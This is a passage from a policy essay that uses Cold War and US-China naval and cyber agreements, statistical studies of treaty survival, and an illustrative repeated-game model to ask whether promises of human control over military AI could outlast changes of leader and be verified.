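In the 1960s American and Soviet crews harassed one another on the open ocean. Ships bumped each other, and aircraft flew low over decks. In May 1968 a Soviet bomber made several close passes of the carrier USS Essex and then crashed into the Norwegian Sea, killing its crew, as Pedrozo (2012) recounts in *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*. The United States had proposed talks that March. The Soviet Union did not accept until November 1970, according to the Federation of American Scientists. John Warner, the US Navy secretary, and Admiral Sergei Gorshkov signed the US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement in May 1972, during Richard Nixon's summit with Leonid Brezhnev in Moscow.

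The agreement requires ships to avoid collisions and keep out of the other fleet's formations, but it did not require either side to give up ships or weapons. Crews may not stage mock attacks, shine lights on the other ship's bridge or launch objects towards it, and pilots may not perform aerobatics overhead. As a rule, each side gives three to five days' notice of anything that might endanger ships or aircraft. Complaints go through the naval attachés in the two capitals, and the two navies meet every year to review what happened.

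The two sides can check most of this without inspectors. A captain knows at once when a destroyer cuts across his bow, and his crew can log the time and position and take photographs.

The agreement on preventing incidents at sea was binding. The State Department's *Prevention of incidents on and over high seas* records that it took effect the day it was signed, 25 May 1972, and that the US government published it in its treaty series. The Senate did not vote on it first, so in American terms it was an executive agreement.

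The first yearly review took place in Washington in May 1973. Vice Admiral J. P. Weinel, who led the Americans, told his delegation to take no interest in secrets and to accept that the Russians might be right, according to Winkler's *Trust Began with a Lie* (2016). An airline had lost the Soviet delegation's luggage. When Admiral Vladimir Alekseyev asked where it was, Weinel said, for reasons he himself never understood, that the Americans were still searching it. Alekseyev took this for honesty and told people he trusted Weinel completely. The review led to a protocol against mock attacks on civilian ships.

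A harder test came in 1980, a few months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. The landing ship USS Harlan County went to the Barents Sea to watch Soviet exercises, and the United States complained of six violations in eight days. After two more incidents, the head of the US Navy considered postponing the agreement's annual review, due in Moscow that May. M. J. Cifrino, a Pentagon legal adviser, argued against a delay, according to *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler, 2022). He said that the Soviets might claim the Americans had breached the agreement and would have to renegotiate it, and that the review was the proper place to complain about the Harlan County.

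Cifrino won, and the delegation went to Moscow, though it declined the usual lavish outings. The Soviet officers were annoyed and kept pointing out that their navy had not invaded Afghanistan.

Ronald Reagan's administration, which took office the next year, kept the reviews and the frugal hospitality. In 1981 the Soviet visitors saw the Smithsonian museums and a home and garden shop in Virginia. John Lehman, Reagan's Navy secretary, said in 1983 that when the Americans complained about a pattern of Soviet harassment, it stopped. After Soviet complaints, the Americans had also changed how their aircraft approached Soviet bombers.

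In September 1983 Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner near Sakhalin Island, and the Soviet Navy then interfered with American and Japanese recovery work. The United States protested through the procedure in the agreement. Admiral Sylvester Foley, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, recalled that the Americans told the Soviets to "cut it out", and that they did. Captain Edward Melanson, who had taken part in the reviews, thought Soviet naval officers valued the agreement because it made them direct partners of the US Navy, unlike the other Soviet services.

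Most of this testimony comes from American officers who had reason to be proud of the agreement. Still, Lehman said in 1985 that incidents were far less frequent than in the 1960s and early 1970s, and a review of Winkler's book from Air University, a US Air Force college, describes a steep fall in their number and severity. The easing of tension in the 1970s may explain part of the fall, since it could have made captains more careful even without an agreement.

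The agreement applied only on the high seas, so its rules were unclear in disputed waters such as parts of the Black Sea, where Soviet ships rammed two American warships in 1988. Zhang argues in *Beyond Competition* that each government mainly wanted to reduce incidents in ways that suited its other aims, and that the agreement changed the form of the confrontation without easing the tension. He may be right about the tension, but the two navies had promised only to stop endangering each other's crews.

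The reviews continued with Russia after the Soviet Union collapsed, although the U.S. Naval Institute, a professional association, notes breaks of several years. *Navy chief* (Copp, 2016) reports that the US Navy ended its regular contact with the Russian navy after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, but still held the annual meeting. By then behaviour had worsened. In April 2016 a Russian attack plane passed an estimated 30 feet from the destroyer USS Donald Cook, and American officers raised such flights at that year's meeting.

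The last known annual review of the U.S.-Russian Incidents at Sea (INCSEA) agreement took place in May 2021, according to the U.S. Navy's *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow* (2021). None is known to have taken place since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Neither government is known to have withdrawn from the agreement, but the reviews, which were its main working part, seem to have stopped.

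### Missiles without targets

In January 1994 Bill Clinton and the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, announced that by 30 May their strategic nuclear missiles would no longer be aimed at any target. The announcement, which appears in govinfo's *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States* (1994), is worded as a political commitment, since the presidents said only what they would order their own forces to do.

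The change was in software. Three of the four American missile types then carried no target data, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The computer in the fourth, the older Minuteman III, needed a constant reference to stay aligned, so the Air Force set it to a point in the open ocean. Crews could restore real targets within seconds or minutes.

The promise had some value because a missile launched by mistake would probably fall into the sea rather than on a city. The Moscow Times' *Strategic Detargeting* gave this as a reason to welcome the change, although neither side had let outside observers confirm the change.

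Even an inspection would have proved little. If an American officer had found ocean coordinates in a Russian silo's computer, the crew could have replaced them with Chicago's within five minutes. According to The Moscow Times' *Nukes Without Targets*, Russian analysts had objected in 1994 that the detargeting promise was impossible to verify.

American officials nevertheless spoke of detargeting as an accomplished fact. In December 1994 Anthony Lake, Clinton's national security adviser, said that Russian missiles no longer targeted American cities. *Russian nuclear missile de-targeting and the presidential narrative* (Waller, 1997), a critical chronology, sets such claims beside a January 1995 interview in which General Igor Sergeyev, who commanded Russia's missile forces, told American television that he could retarget and launch most of his weapons from his war room "in a matter of minutes".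 The two statements are compatible, because missiles aimed away from American cities could quickly be aimed back at them. Some in Congress wanted more than an official's word, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Mutual Detargeting* lists legislation on having the president certify what Russia had done.

In Paris in May 1997, Yeltsin announced that Russia would remove the warheads from missiles aimed at members of the NATO alliance. His aides quickly explained that he meant only that Russia would stop aiming missiles at those countries, as the Arms Control Association's *Yeltsin Offers (Confusing) 'Detargeting' Pledge* (1997) recounts. This was a much weaker pledge, because a missile that still has its warhead can be re-aimed at a city within minutes. Yeltsin's staff settled which version was official, but no American or Chinese official is known to have done the same for Bessent's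 three accounts of Shenzhen.

No crisis has publicly tested the 1994 promise, and it is hard to imagine how one could. If either country reloaded its old targets during a tense period, the other probably never found out. A promise like this can formally last indefinitely because neither country gives up anything by keeping it, and breaking it leaves no public trace.

### The 2015 promise on commercial hacking

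On 25 September 2015 Obama and Xi promised that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" the hacking of companies to steal trade secrets for commercial gain. The promise did not cover ordinary espionage. The two governments announced it in separate statements, which may have rested on an undisclosed agreement.

Private companies did the public checking because they saw the break-ins on their clients' networks. The American security company FireEye reviewed 72 hacker groups that it suspected of working from China or for Chinese interests. It found 262 intrusions by these groups between early 2013 and mid-2016, 182 of them in the United States. FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016) charts the number active each month. That number fell from more than 70 in April 2014 to fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016).

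That is a fall of more than 90 per cent. It began in mid-2014, more than a year before the promise, although *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016), a Reuters report carried in Fortune, opened by saying that China appeared to be keeping its word. The steepest drop came in the summer of 2015, before Xi's visit to Washington, and FireEye suggested that China might have wanted to avoid bad publicity during the visit.

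FireEye's analysts preferred other explanations for the longer decline:

- Xi was bringing military hackers under central command. He was also cracking down on officials who used state resources for their own purposes, which may have included hacking for private clients.
- In 2013 FireEye's Mandiant unit had publicly traced years of theft to a particular unit of the Chinese army.
- In May 2014 American prosecutors charged five Chinese officers. The following April Obama authorised sanctions for serious hacking, and a week before Xi's visit he said that the United States was preparing measures against China.

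The last explanation fits the timing well, since the charges came just before the decline began. It also makes the promise's effect harder to judge. If China both cut back on hacking and made the promise to avoid sanctions, the promise reflected the decline rather than causing it. But a government may also start to keep a promise while it is still negotiating, so a decline before the signing does not rule out that the promise had an effect.

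FireEye's figures cover only the networks its customers and products gave it access to. The company also sold the service of exposing hackers, so it had a commercial interest in the idea that exposure works. Hackers who became better at hiding would look the same in these data as hackers who had stopped. Will Glass, a FireEye analyst, told FCW that China was not necessarily "packing up and going home" and was perhaps recalculating how to use cyber espionage.

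Even a perfect count of break-ins would not have shown whether China kept its promise, because the promise depended on the purpose of a theft. Between August 2015 and March 2016, one group broke into an American technology company and collected files on navigation software, which can guide a missile or improve a commercial product. If the files went to the Chinese army, the theft was ordinary spying, and if they went to a Chinese manufacturer, it broke the promise. The victim could not see who used the files.

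FireEye's count ends in May 2016, eight months before Obama left office, so it contains no evidence on whether the promise held under the next president.

### The US–China maritime talks

The American and Chinese defence departments signed their own maritime agreement in 1998. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, they took many provisions from the 1972 text but left out the signals that American and Soviet ships had used with each other. The American negotiators also avoided the phrase "incidents at sea" because it sounded like the Cold War.

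The US-China Maritime Military Consultative Agreement (MMCA) was mainly a promise to hold meetings. Watching America's *US Return to Asia* (2012) calls it vague and counts only nine clauses, the most important of which requires a yearly meeting of two or three days. *US-China Maritime Military Consultative Agreement (MMCA) 2024*, from the Vietnamese South China Sea site Nghiên cứu Biển Đông, describes it as not legally binding.

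The 1998 maritime consultation agreement between China and the United States was meant to prevent military accidents, but in April 2001 a Chinese fighter and an American surveillance plane collided off the Chinese coast. After a later dispute over an American ship in the South China Sea, the Federation of American Scientists' *Incidents at Sea* judged the agreement inadequate and recommended one modeled on the 1972 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union. The Diplomat's *The US-China MOU on Air and Maritime Encounters* (2014) blamed the poor results of the talks on disagreement about basic principles. China and the United States disagreed about what foreign forces may do near a coast, so an encounter that one side considered lawful could look like a provocation to the other.

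Pedrozo opposed copying the Soviet agreement with China. In an article excerpted in UNCLOS Debate's *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*, he argued that the Soviet Navy had operated all over the world but China's had not reached that standing, so an agreement would give it prestige it had not earned. The same prestige had helped keep Soviet officers loyal to the 1972 rules, so it might also help an agreement with China work.

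In 2014 the two defence departments signed a memorandum on safe behaviour in encounters at sea and in the air, which provides for a yearly assessment of incidents. This brought the Chinese arrangement closer to the Soviet one, because officers now had specific cases to discuss in the talks.

The US-China maritime safety talks stopped in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, according to UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027*. Joint Forces News' *Military Maritime Consultative Agreement (MMCA) Working Group* (2024) dates the last meeting before the break to December 2021. Officers met again in Honolulu on 3 and 4 April 2024, as Clark (2024) reported in *U.S., Chinese military officials resume talks on operational safety*. The two sides had gone 28 months without meeting, at a time when Pelosi's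 visit had made an accident at sea more dangerous.

They have met twice a year since. They held the first session of Trump's second term in Shanghai in early April 2025, according to CGTN's *China, U.S. hold military maritime consultative agreement working group meeting* (2025). An article carried by AL24 News describes it as the first working-level military meeting of that term. The latest session ran from 18 to 20 November 2026, while Trump and Xi were meeting in Shenzhen, and included a review of the 2014 rules, according to China Military Online's *China, US hold annual session of 2026 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement* (2026).

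In 2025, a year with no known AI talks, naval officers from the two countries still met on schedule in April and November. Neither the change of president nor the tariff dispute stopped all dialogue on security. The founding text of the maritime talks provided for a yearly meeting, and it was certain officers' job to attend, whereas the Lima promise had no scheduled meeting and no officials assigned to one.

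### A line between generals

Direct contact between senior commanders is a simpler arrangement, because either side can use it without first agreeing on rules. The United States and Russia had such a channel, but reports differ on when they stopped using it. Crane's *US and Russia agree to restart military-to-military talks*, a Bloomberg report, places the break shortly after the 2022 invasion of Ukraine, while gCaptain's *Military meeting with Russia and Ukraine* (2026) places it in the autumn of 2021. Either way, the two nuclear powers had no regular contact at that level for most of a war in which a stray missile could have brought them into conflict.

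The US and Russia still had some contact. Winkler mentions that the US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, spoke to his Russian counterpart for an hour in 2022, but such calls depended on both ministers deciding to talk.

The United States and Russia agreed to restore their military communication channel in February 2026, during talks in Abu Dhabi about ending the war in Ukraine. It connects General Alexus Grynkewich, who commands American forces in Europe, with General Valery Gerasimov, the chief of Russia's general staff. New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' nuclear arsenals, expired the same day. Both sides had been able to check compliance with that treaty through inspections and exchanges of information, which telephone calls cannot replace. Restoring the channel was easier than extending the treaty, partly because the channel limits no weapons.

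The US and Chinese militaries are still working out crisis arrangements. Their working group on crisis communication met for the fourth time in Washington on 2 and 3 November 2026, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). This group is the most likely to handle the memorandum China announced in September.

The American protest of 1983 over the Korean airliner shows that a communication channel is more useful when both sides have agreed on a rule. The United States complained about conduct that both navies had already agreed to avoid, and the attaché who received the complaint knew what it was about. Without a shared rule to cite, a general who calls a rival can usefully explain his own side's actions and ask about the other's, but he has no agreed basis for demanding that anything stop.

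### What the lasting arrangements have in common

| | Promise | Form | Means of checking | First serious test | Later history |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents at Sea, 1972 | Safe conduct by ships and aircraft | Binding executive agreement | Crews see breaches; yearly review | Afghanistan and the Harlan County, 1980 | Reviews under many leaders; none known since 2021 |
| Missile targeting, 1994 | Not to aim missiles at each other | Political commitment | None | None known | Impossible to tell from outside |
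| Commercial hacking, 2015 | No theft of trade secrets for commercial gain | Parallel announcements, perhaps with an undisclosed text | Victims and security companies see break-ins, not their purpose | Continued break-ins in 2015 and 2016 | Fewer intrusions up to mid-2016, for disputed reasons |
| US–China maritime talks, 1998 | To meet every year; rules of behaviour added in 2014 | Agreement between defence departments, reportedly non-binding | Crews see breaches; meetings are announced | Aircraft collision, 2001 | Stopped in 2022, resumed in 2024, still running |
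| US–Russian commanders' channel | To stay in contact | Arrangement between militaries | Each side knows whether the other answers | The Ukraine war | Silent for about four years, restored in 2026 |

The two naval arrangements have the longest record of regular meetings. In each, people on both sides could see the conduct it covered, and the same people met every year to raise complaints about it. They had a personal stake, because a collision would kill sailors and pilots on both sides. Neither arrangement limited weapons, so a leader who disliked the other country gained little by ending one.

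Legal form explains less about how long these agreements lasted. The 1972 agreement was binding and the Chinese agreement reportedly is not, yet both survived changes of president. Cifrino feared that postponing a meeting might count as a breach, which suggests that the 1972 agreement's binding status helped in 1980, but it did not keep the reviews going after 2021.

Disputes between the two governments seem to have disrupted these understandings more than elections did. The US-China maritime talks stopped because of a dispute over Taiwan while Joe Biden and Xi Jinping were both in office, and they continued when Donald Trump replaced Biden. The yearly reviews with the Soviet Navy went on much as before when Ronald Reagan replaced Jimmy Carter. If this pattern holds for AI, a crisis over Taiwan is a greater threat to the US-China AI dialogue than the next American election.

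An arrangement can last without being useful. The maritime talks with China continued for years with poor results, and some arrangements may last because they require so little that nobody bothers to end them. There is better evidence that the 1972 agreement worked, since each navy changed particular practices after the other complained.

Five cases cannot prove any of this. They are also famous cases that historians and institutions have documented, whereas arrangements that lapsed unnoticed left fewer records. A pattern found in the remembered cases may be just as common among the forgotten failures, and only a much larger sample could show whether it is. None of the five concerned AI, which is harder to monitor than warships because warships are few and easy to identify and anyone can copy a program without being seen.

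With that caution, the Lima promise looks most like the missile promise of 1994. Both concern what happens inside a nuclear command system, and a government could keep or break either one without the other side seeing any change. The Shenzhen promise partly resembles the hacking promise. An army could see that a drone had struck its command post but not whether a person had approved the strike, just as a company could see a theft but not who benefited.

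A promise on military AI that followed the naval model more closely would cover conduct the other side can see. For example, the two navies could agree that an uncrewed boat must stay at least 500 metres from a foreign warship and turn away when it receives a set signal. A captain could use radar and a radio to check both, whether a person or a program was steering. The rule would not guarantee human control, since a program could follow it, but it would reduce the danger that makes people want human control at sea. The maritime working group is due to meet again in 2027, and uncrewed boats would fit its agenda better than the agenda of a dialogue run by trade officials.

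## What statistical studies and simple models say about leader change

Researchers have looked for patterns in samples of up to several thousand agreements, since a few famous cases cannot show whether new leaders usually drop their predecessors' promises. In those samples, American treaties last longer than executive agreements, and democracies are no more likely to abandon a military alliance after a new leader takes over than at other times. None of the samples concerns AI. The three most relevant to how long agreements last end in 2001, 2004 and 2012. Leaders have chosen non-binding promises for AI, and none of those three samples tracks such promises over time.

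### How long American agreements last

Nyarko's *Giving the Treaty a Purpose* compared the lifespans of 7,966 agreements that the United States concluded between 1982 and 2012. He took them from the State Department's annual list of treaties and other agreements in force, and treated an agreement as over once it dropped off the list. About 5 per cent were treaties that went to a Senate vote, and the rest were executive agreements. A fifth of the agreements ended during the period, after 7.3 years on average.

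Nyarko used a Cox model, which estimates how much a given feature raises or lowers an agreement's risk of ending in any year. The model can include agreements that were still in force when the data stopped. Nyarko adjusted for the president who signed, the agreement's subject, the partner country and the president's strength in the Senate. Treaties lasted longer in every version of the analysis.

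He estimates that a typical treaty from 1982 had a 15 per cent chance of ending by 2012, and a typical executive agreement a 50 per cent chance. "Typical" here means a defence agreement with Mexico signed under Reagan, because those were the most common subject, partner and president in the data. These figures appear to be cumulative hazards, which add up the risk from each year and exceed the true probability when the risk is large. Converted to probabilities, they are about 14 and 39 per cent, which matches the survival curves in the same study.

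Some executive agreements rest on the president's authority alone, and these might be especially fragile. The State Department's list does not identify them, but earlier counts put them at 5 or 6 per cent of all agreements. Nyarko therefore made the conservative assumption that the shortest-lived tenth were all of this kind and removed them, but treaties still lasted longer.

The sample is less informative about military promises than its size suggests. Only 1 per cent of the defence agreements were treaties, so there are few cases for comparing treaties with other defence agreements. The sample also omits secret agreements. An agreement can stay on the list long after everyone has stopped acting on it. The 1972 naval agreement with Moscow, for example, would count as surviving even though its yearly reviews seem to have ended.

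Koremenos (2019), in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, made the more basic objection that Nyarko left out how long the parties meant each agreement to last. Many agreements end because they reach the end date written into them. She gives the example of four agreements under which the United States sold surplus farm goods to Taiwan in the 1950s and 1960s, each replacing the last with new quantities and conditions. A count like Nyarko's would show a series of endings, although the two governments were cooperating throughout.

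Koremenos's own evidence comes from a random sample of 234 agreements from around the world, concluded between 1925 and 2004. Among the 76 that included the United States, executive agreements were far more likely than treaties to deal with unpredictable conditions, such as swings in crop prices, and to have a fixed end date. These differences were statistically significant despite the small sample. So part of the gap that Nyarko found probably reflects the kinds of problems presidents use each form for. It is hard to say how much, because Koremenos did not rerun Nyarko's analysis with end dates included.

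She also argues that a long duration does not show that an agreement requires governments to change much. The 1962 coffee agreement set export quotas for a limited period, and governments renegotiated them in 1968, 1976 and 1983. Brazil's share fell from 39.2 to 30.8 per cent during that time. The convention against racial discrimination has no end date, but she thinks it required much less change from the United States than the coffee quotas did.

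Her argument fits military AI fairly well. Nobody knows what autonomous weapons will be able to do in five years, and a government that fears being stuck with a bad rule may refuse to sign one without an end date. Suppose two navies agree on a two-year rule for how far uncrewed boats must stay from foreign warships, then replace it twice as the boats get faster. Under Nyarko's method, this would count as two failures in six years. The Lima sentence on nuclear weapons, which has no end date and requires no change, could outlast all three rules without affecting anyone's conduct.

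### Changes of leader and broken alliances

An agreement's form matters less if new leaders keep old promises anyway. Leeds, Mattes and Vogel (2009), in *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments*, studied bilateral military alliances between 1919 and 2001. They counted a new leader as a change only when that leader drew support from different groups in society than the predecessor had, since a successor with the same backers has less reason to change course. They then asked whether the country abandoned an alliance before its scheduled end, which avoids the problem that Koremenos found in Nyarko's data.

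Leeds and Mattes (2022), in *Domestic Interests, Democracy, and Foreign Policy Change*, found that a change in the leader's supporters was associated with more broken alliances in non-democracies but had no effect in democracies, even though democracies replace their leaders often. They attribute this difference to how democracies choose leaders and make policy, which gives a new leader less reason and less opportunity to overturn what the last one did. They found the same pattern in economic sanctions and UN General Assembly votes.

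Trade was the exception, as both democracies and other countries were more likely to change trade policy when a leader with different supporters took office. That is a bad sign for the American dialogue with China on AI, which officials hold alongside their trade consultations. Evidence on trade disputes is more reassuring. Rosendorff and Smith (2015) found that a change of leader in an autocracy greatly raised the risk of a dispute at the World Trade Organization, while a change in a democracy did not raise it and may have lowered it. Both findings can be true, because a new government may change its tariffs without anyone filing a case.

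The move from Biden to Trump probably counts as a change of supporters as the researchers define it. Their evidence suggests it should not have made the United States much more likely to break an alliance. But their explanation for that stability applies poorly to the Lima promise. A president who wants to leave an alliance faces senators, generals and allied governments with a stake in it, and must announce the withdrawal. The Lima promise can lapse without any announcement, and data sets of broken alliances would not record the lapse.

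Another reason for caution is that democracies may look reliable because they promise less. In *Careful Commitments*, Chiba, Johnson and Leeds argue that democratic leaders expect serious consequences for breaking their word, so they design alliances they expect to be able to honour. They may prefer limited or flexible terms. For example, a president and his successor will rarely break a promise that only requires them to consult an ally in a crisis.

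The alliance study suggests a risk for China that events since 2023 could not reveal, because Xi has been in power the whole time. If a successor had different backers, perhaps commanders who wanted faster weapons, the study gives some reason to expect that China would be less likely to keep old promises. But the study covers promises between allies, and the United States and China are rivals. A rival's promise might be more fragile because there is less goodwill, or less fragile because it covers only what both sides already want.

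### Promises that nobody counts

Researchers can measure how long treaties last because governments keep lists of them. There has been no such list for non-binding agreements. Bradley and colleagues found that the American executive branch had not centrally monitored or collected these agreements, or systematically reported them to Congress or the public. Recent legislation has partly closed this gap.

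The roughly three thousand American documents they gathered are good evidence of how governments write such agreements, but weak evidence of how long the agreements last. A survival study needs a start date and an end date for each promise, and many non-binding promises fade without a clear end. If nobody can say when the Lima sentence stopped guiding American policy, or whether it has, a statistician cannot include it in the study. The documents that agencies lost or never released may also have been the least important ones. If so, the surviving sample makes non-binding agreements look longer-lasting than they are.

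The political scientist Charles Lipson gave the classic account of why governments choose informal agreements in 1991. They are quick to make, easy to keep out of public view and easy to revise. All three advantages matter for military AI:

- **Speed.** Bessent announced the Shenzhen promise the day after the leaders met. A treaty would have needed months of drafting and then a Senate vote.
- **Secrecy.** Two armed forces might agree on what their automatic defences will treat as an attack. If they published the limits, a third country could fly its drones just inside them.
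- **Revision.** Officials who wrote a rule for drones that fly at 100 kilometres an hour can change it by exchanging letters when the drones reach 300.

Each advantage has a drawback when leaders change. Officials may never have settled what a quickly made promise means. A new defence minister may not know about a secret promise, and the public cannot complain that he has dropped it. If two officials can revise a text by letter, a single official can also abandon it that way. Hathaway's *Nonbinding International Agreements* lists the advantages of binding agreements, including that domestic courts may help to enforce them.

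### Why a stronger form need not make a promise last

Governments choose the form of an agreement, and they may save the stronger form for promises they already mean to keep. Nyarko's figures therefore do not by themselves show that the United States and China should turn their promise on AI into a treaty. Duck of Minerva (2013), a blog on international politics, argued more generally that states seldom join an institution that requires something they don't intend to do, so members' usual compliance is little evidence of the institution's effect.

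Treaties could outlast executive agreements simply because governments use them for the promises they most want to keep. Suppose governments make 100 promises to each other. Both sides badly want 40 of them, and 10 per cent of these end within thirty years. The other 60 are half-hearted, and 50 per cent of them end in that time. If the governments put the 40 into treaties and the 60 into executive agreements, the executive agreements will fail five times as often. Because the form has no effect in this example, turning a half-hearted promise into a treaty would leave its chance of ending at 50 per cent.

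Nyarko's own explanation is partly of this kind. He argues that because a treaty needs the votes of two thirds of the Senate, presidents will seek one only for promises they take seriously, and foreign governments can read the choice as a signal. If that is right, treaties should have the largest advantage when the Senate is hardest to persuade. His estimates weakly support this. A treaty's yearly risk of ending was about 73 per cent lower than an executive agreement's when the president was weak in the Senate, and about 69 per cent lower when he was strong. Nyarko calls this result preliminary because no president in the period could have won two thirds without votes from the other party.

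Other studies give different reasons for the choice of form, and those reasons lead to different conclusions about whether form itself affects how long agreements last. According to Nyarko's summary, Lisa Martin examined 4,953 agreements and found that presidents used treaties for more valuable relationships. If so, treaties may last because the relationships do. Oona Hathaway examined 3,119 agreements and concluded that the choice mostly follows old habits in each subject. If officials use treaties for extradition only out of habit, the choice reveals little about how serious they are. A difference in survival between otherwise similar agreements would then be better evidence that form matters.

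Making an agreement a formal treaty could also, in itself, make governments more likely to keep it. Nyarko compares treaties to the "pinky swear", which children treat as more serious than an ordinary promise although nothing makes it so. A child who breaks one won't be believed the next time. Similarly, a president who keeps treaties even when they are inconvenient will be believed when he offers another, which gives him a reason to keep them. According to a Duck of Minerva post, formal commitments may also strengthen people at home who want the government to comply, but those who would lose from compliance matter too. A treaty on human control would help officers who distrust automatic weapons, but the companies that sell those weapons might mobilize against it.

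A treaty on military AI would probably be good evidence that both governments were serious when they made it. The lack of a treaty is poor evidence that they weren't, because a president who was sincere about human control might still want to avoid a Senate fight over ratification.

### A repeated game with invented numbers

Whether a country keeps a promise also depends on what it would gain by cheating, how likely the other side is to notice, and how long the deal would otherwise last. A repeated game, a simple model in which two players face the same choice every year, shows how these factors combine. The numbers below are illustrative, because nobody has measured what a navy gains by secretly removing its officers from a decision.

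Norland and Sorland, the two invented countries from earlier, have promised that a human will decide every missile launch from their warships. Consider Sorland's choice while Norland complies. The letters stand for what Sorland gets in a year:

- **T = 5** if it cheats while Norland complies. Its ships secretly fire faster than Norland's.
- **R = 3** if both comply. Neither navy has to fear the other's software.
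- **P = 1** if there is no deal. Both automate, and an accident could start a war.

Sorland gives next year a weight of δ = 0.9, so a benefit next year counts for 90 per cent of the same benefit today. The chance that a successor drops the deal in any given year is q. Multiplying δ by the chance that the deal survives gives w = δ(1 − q), which is how much next year's deal is worth to Sorland now. The yearly chance that Norland detects cheating is d, and detection ends the deal for good.

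If Sorland cheats for one year, it gains T − R, which is 2. What it puts at risk is the future of the deal. Each year of mutual compliance is worth R − P more than having no deal, which is also 2. Next year's 2 counts for 2 times w, the following year's for 2 times w times w, and so on. Added up without end, the future of the deal is worth w(R − P) / (1 − w). Sorland loses this only if Norland catches it, so the expected loss is d times that amount. Compliance pays when the expected loss is at least as large as the gain, which means that:

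d ≥ (T − R)(1 − w) / (w(R − P))

If no successor ever drops the deal, w is 0.9 and the deal's future is worth 18 to Sorland. Cheating gains it 2 at once, so an 11 per cent chance of detection (2 in 18) is enough to deter it. If the yearly chance that a successor drops the deal, q, is 25 per cent, w falls to 0.675 and the future is worth only about 4.2. Norland then has to catch cheating 48 per cent of the time to deter it. If q is 50 per cent, the future is worth about 1.6, less than the immediate gain of 2, so Sorland would cheat even if detection were certain. With these payoffs, detection can no longer deter cheating once q passes about 44 per cent.

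The table adds a case in which cheating is less tempting, with T at 3.5 instead of 5.

| Yearly chance that a successor drops the deal | Detection needed if T = 5 | Detection needed if T = 3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 11% | 3% |
| 10% | 23% | 6% |
| 25% | 48% | 12% |
| 50% | No level is enough | 31% |

A smaller temptation to cheat can offset a lot of political instability. At T = 3.5, a deal with a 50 per cent risk of disappearing each year needs less detection than a deal at T = 5 with a 25 per cent risk. Negotiators can rarely do much about the next election, but they can choose a rule that requires little sacrifice. Keeping a required distance between ships is probably a smaller sacrifice for a navy than accepting a ban on automatic fire.

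Sorland has less reason to comply if it expects a new leader to drop the deal, whether that leader is its own or Norland's. q can also cover any other event that would end the deal whether or not anyone cheated, such as a tariff war or a crisis over Taiwan. Such disputes seem to have interrupted past security talks more often than elections did, so they may contribute more to q than leader change does.

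In the model, the risk is the same every year, but elections come on fixed dates. Suppose Norland always changes presidents after four years, the deal is safe in between, and each new president drops it half the time. For Sorland to comply in every year, the chance of detection must be about 24 per cent in the first year of a term and about 43 per cent in the last. On this reasoning, the months before an American election would be a bad time to reduce checking.

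### What the game leaves out

The model is too optimistic because it leaves some things out. It assumes that Norland never wrongly accuses Sorland, although an outsider will find it hard to tell from a ship's behaviour whether a person or a program fired. If a false alarm also ends the deal, Sorland may lose the deal even while complying, so it has less to lose by cheating. With the payoffs used here and T at 5, each percentage point in the yearly chance of a false alarm adds two points to the required chance of detection. A 5 per cent chance of a false alarm would raise the requirement from 11 to 21 per cent if there is no risk from a successor, and from 48 to 58 per cent if that risk is 25 per cent.

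The payoffs in the model also never change. If better software raised the temptation, T, from 5 to 7 while the yearly risk from a successor was 10 per cent, the detection needed would roughly double, from 23 to 47 per cent, and a rule that had worked in one decade could fail in the next. This is another argument for the short, renewable agreements Koremenos describes, which the two sides could renegotiate before the temptation grew too large.

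The model also leaves out the harm to Norland if it complies while Sorland cheats. Losing a ship to a faster enemy could be far worse than having no deal. A country that fears this may refuse to sign even when the formula predicts that its rival would comply, or it may prepare secretly to automate as soon as it has doubts. The more harm Norland could suffer in one bad year, the less it would be reassured by a good chance of discovering the cheating afterwards.

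In other ways the game is too harsh, because real governments can do more than ignore a breach or end the deal. Koremenos points out that monitoring lets each side answer a breach in kind even when the agreement sets no formal punishment. American and Soviet naval officers often just complained, and some of the dangerous behaviour stopped. A small response deters less than ending the deal would, but Norland is more likely to carry it out, and one mistake by a junior officer would not end years of cooperation.

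The model's largest omission is the case of a country that does not want to cheat. A government may keep people in charge of its nuclear weapons, whatever its rival does, because it fears its own software. If a secret switch to automatic launch would make Sorland less safe, T is no higher than R and may be lower. The formula then requires no detection, and the promise survives a change of leader as long as the new leader shares that fear. The deal would still be useful if it persuaded Norland to keep its own people in charge. But Norland cannot see Sorland's payoffs, so it cannot tell from the promise alone whether Sorland would gain by cheating.

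## How human control of military AI could be verified

Norland and Sorland, the invented countries in the repeated game, could count each other's missile launchers without much trouble, because launchers are large and the number on a base usually stays the same from one day to the next. A promise that a person decides each launch is harder to verify because it concerns a program, a procedure and a few seconds of an officer's attention, all inside systems that a state keeps highly secret. Udinmwen pointed out that neither the United States nor China has publicly explained how anyone would monitor the promise reported from Shenzhen.

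*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), an assessment led from Oxford University, rates the verifiability of rules on AI-enabled weapons as "very limited" today and "limited" after five years of serious effort. Researchers have worked on checking limits on autonomous weapons for more than a decade, so the low rating is not due to a lack of study. The main obstacle is that almost any detail of a weapon's design could help an enemy defeat it, so an inspector who learns enough to confirm compliance may also learn enough to help defeat the weapon.

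### Three claims in one promise

If Sorland says that a human decides every missile launch from its warships, Norland has three claims to check:

- No system can order a launch without a person.
- The person has enough time and information to refuse.
- Both of these stay true after Sorland updates its software.

It is hard to prove that no system can act alone. Norland would have to examine every program and circuit that can reach a launcher on every ship, and a single ship that fired by itself would disprove the claim.

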